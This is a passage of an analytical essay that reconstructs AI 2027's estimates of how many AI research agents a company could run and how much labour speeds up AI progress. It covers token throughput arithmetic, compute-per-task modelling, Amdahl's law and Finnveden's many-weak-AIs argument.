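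Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the same year of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a very capable model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* applies his phrase to a later stage of *AI 2027*, in which 400,000 copies of a superintelligent AI work together. Amodei's description doesn't fully specify what the geniuses could do, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* infers that they could automate all or nearly all AI research. Amodei expected them to speed up science by much less than their thinking speed suggests, because experiments, biological processes and legal processes would still take time.

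### Rebuilding the 300,000 copies

*AI 2027*'s supporting research includes a calculation of how many agents a company could run. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) assumes that in early 2027 the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, equivalent to 4,000 chips that the company would design itself. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read from it at 720 terabytes a second.

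The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes when stored in four bits each. Each agent also needs space for its own session, which averages 20,000 tokens of text. Dean's totals imply about 25 gigabytes per agent, which assumes fairly heavy compression of the stored text.

Agents on the same chips share the reading of the model's weights but not of their own stored text, so the speed of each agent is

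tokens per second = reading speed of the chips / (5 + 0.025 × number of agents)

If one chip serves 440 agents, each agent runs at 720 / 16, or 45 tokens a second. If ten chips together serve only ten agents, each runs at 7,200 / 5.25, or about 1,370 (Dean rounds to 1,350). If four chips serve 300 agents, each runs at 2,880 / 12.5, or 230 tokens a second. With 4,000 chips, 1,000 such groups can serve 300,000 agents at 230 tokens a second, which are Dean's figures for the first quarter of 2027.

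| Arrangement | Agents on 1,000 chips | Tokens a second for each | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip for 440 agents | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| 4 chips for 300 agents | 75,000 | 230 | 17 million |
| 10 chips for 10 agents | 1,000 | 1,370 | 1.4 million |

The same chips produce 14 times as many tokens in the slowest arrangement as in the fastest. A company that measured its workforce in tokens would choose the slowest, even if it needed one long chain of reasoning finished by tomorrow. Dean assumes that OpenBrain would want to balance speed against the number of copies, and expects it to value speed more by 2028 because each extra copy would add less.

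Dean describes 230 tokens a second as about 20 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at around 11.5 tokens a second, or 690 a minute. At that rate, 200,000 copies producing 400 tokens a second would match the thinking of about 7 million people. *AI 2027* equates the copies with 1.5 million top coders, which implies that an AI token is worth roughly a fifth of a token of human thought.

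Most of the physical inputs are reasonable for their time, but Dean calls his figures for how the company divides its chips, including the 6%, "a best guess not an informed forecast". Doubling the 6% would double the number of agents. Actual capacity to run agents is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that it had grown 4.6 times worldwide in a year, while the world's computing power had grown 2.6 times.

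### Computing power per task

GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation could change the economy, does without a conversion from tokens to thought. It divides work into many tasks and gives each a requirement in computing power. AI can take over a task once the effective compute used in training passes that task's threshold, and the chips available then limit how much of the task it does:

amount of work = computing power assigned to the task / computing power needed per unit of work

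A translation and a chip design can have very different requirements, so a company with spare capacity doesn't automatically have spare chip designers. A measure that accounts for these differences and isn't affected by a new tokeniser has advantages over copies multiplied by speed.

The weak point of these forecasts is the threshold they set for human-level AI. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE takes this threshold from estimates based on the human brain, and models the period from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. The plausible estimates of the brain's computing speed in Carlsmith's report differ by a factor of 10,000. With its median settings, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034. A similar, earlier model by Davidson gave 2040, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms its median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

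### From fast coding to faster research

Whether a company counts its workforce in tokens or in computing power, it still has to turn that labour into progress. The simplest limit on this is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 how little a computer gains when only part of a program gets faster. In the same way, if coding takes up half of an engineer's day, speeding up coding alone can't make the day's work go more than twice as fast.

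Suppose an agent spends 60% of its time on a task producing tokens and 40% waiting for tests and programs to run. If it produced tokens ten times as fast, it would finish the task 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. If it produced them infinitely fast, it would finish 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, times as fast, so speeding up token production more than tenfold would add little.

Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same reasoning to the superhuman coder. They estimate that it would make coding about 100 times as fast, because it is 30 times as fast as the best engineer and runs in many more copies. They forecast that algorithmic progress would be only five times as fast, because a research team also waits for experiments, discusses the results and decides what to try next. The AI 2027 scenario uses a factor of four.

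On Amdahl's law alone, a fivefold gain would require coding to have taken about 81% of the research cycle, which is too much. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach that figure by arguing that a team whose coding took almost no time would reorganise its work. It could temporarily give all its computing power to the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times as fast), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste an experiment (1.2 to 2), and test more things in each one (1.1 to 1.5). They reduce the gain by a factor of 0.8 to 1 because copies of a single model share the same blind spots. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 5.8.

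The list is plausible, but the same method gave a figure for a superhuman researcher that AI 2027 rejected as far too high. The factors multiplied to 417, and the forecast instead used 25, from a different method. It acknowledges that this is a reason to think its figure for the coder is too high as well.

These multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress. The group attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to growth in computing power. If 1.5 million top coders made algorithmic progress four times as fast and computing power kept growing at the same rate, overall progress would be about 2.5 times as fast.

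### Nine hundred times the labour

The forecast for the superhuman researcher is a better test of the step from labour to progress, because it starts with labour alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine replacing every researcher at a company with a copy that works 30 times as fast. With the same chips, each researcher has a thirtieth as much computing power for every hour of thinking. They estimate that this cuts progress per hour of thinking to 22% of normal, so the company would progress about 7 times as fast overall (30 × 0.22).

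AI 2027 next multiplies the number of researchers by 30. It estimates that this only triples progress, because many research steps have to follow one another. The company now has 900 times the labour and about 20 times the progress. Making every researcher as good as the best one multiplies progress by another 2.5, and the loss of variety among copies roughly halves it, so the final multiplier is about 26.

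The estimated gain depends mostly on the 22% figure, which is based on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that with a tenth of their computing power, they would work at 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because researchers at the leading companies depend more on computing power. Using 60% would have given a gain of about 14 instead of 7, and the lowest answer, 20%, would have given less than 3. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

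Dean expects the share of OpenBrain's computing power used for experiments to rise from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. He expects the share used to run AI researchers, and so to generate their tokens, to level off at 6% from early 2027, because there would be too few chips for additional researchers' experiments.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, covers the debate over whether a chip shortage would stop an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. In the scenario, smarter researchers respond to the shortage by using chips more efficiently. Sceptics reply that finding those efficiencies also takes experiments, so a company might need superhuman researchers before it could escape the limit. The group's later model partly reflects this objection. In that model, coding matters less and less once experiments are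 the bottleneck, and the speed of any explosion depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

### Many weak AIs before a strong one

The limits described so far make AI labour worth less than the number of copies multiplied by their speed would suggest. Lukas Finnveden, who studies risks from advanced AI, gives a reason to expect a large effect earlier. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that the same chips can afterwards run a huge number of copies. If each token were worth as much as a second of a human researcher's thinking, the copies would do far more research than all the people in the field. AI will therefore start to contribute more than people do while a token is still worth much less than a second of human thought.

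Suppose, using the numbers in AI 2027, that a company has 5,000 researchers at work and its AI produces 80 million tokens a second. If contributions simply add up, the AI matches the researchers when each token is worth 1/16,000 of a second of a researcher's time. If only one token in a hundred were useful, each useful token would have to be worth 1/160 of a second. In either case, AI could be doing half of the company's research even if each copy were clearly worse than a person.

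The main question is whether many weak contributions add up. A thousand people who can't do calculus can't together do the work of one mathematician. But contributions do add up on work that a company can split and check, such as searching for bugs or tuning a training run, and a model can often give a better answer by using more tokens. In 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as many tokens. Each extra token added very little, but together they raised the score by about 12 points.

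Events in 2026 fit Finnveden's argument fairly well. METR credits AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic, yet in METR's tests the best models still couldn't design a useful new evaluation. Forecasters who expected no effect on research until a model matched a good researcher would have predicted it too late. Counting every token as a token of human thought would have led them to expect it too early, because by that measure OpenAI already had the equivalent of 80 million workers in 2025.
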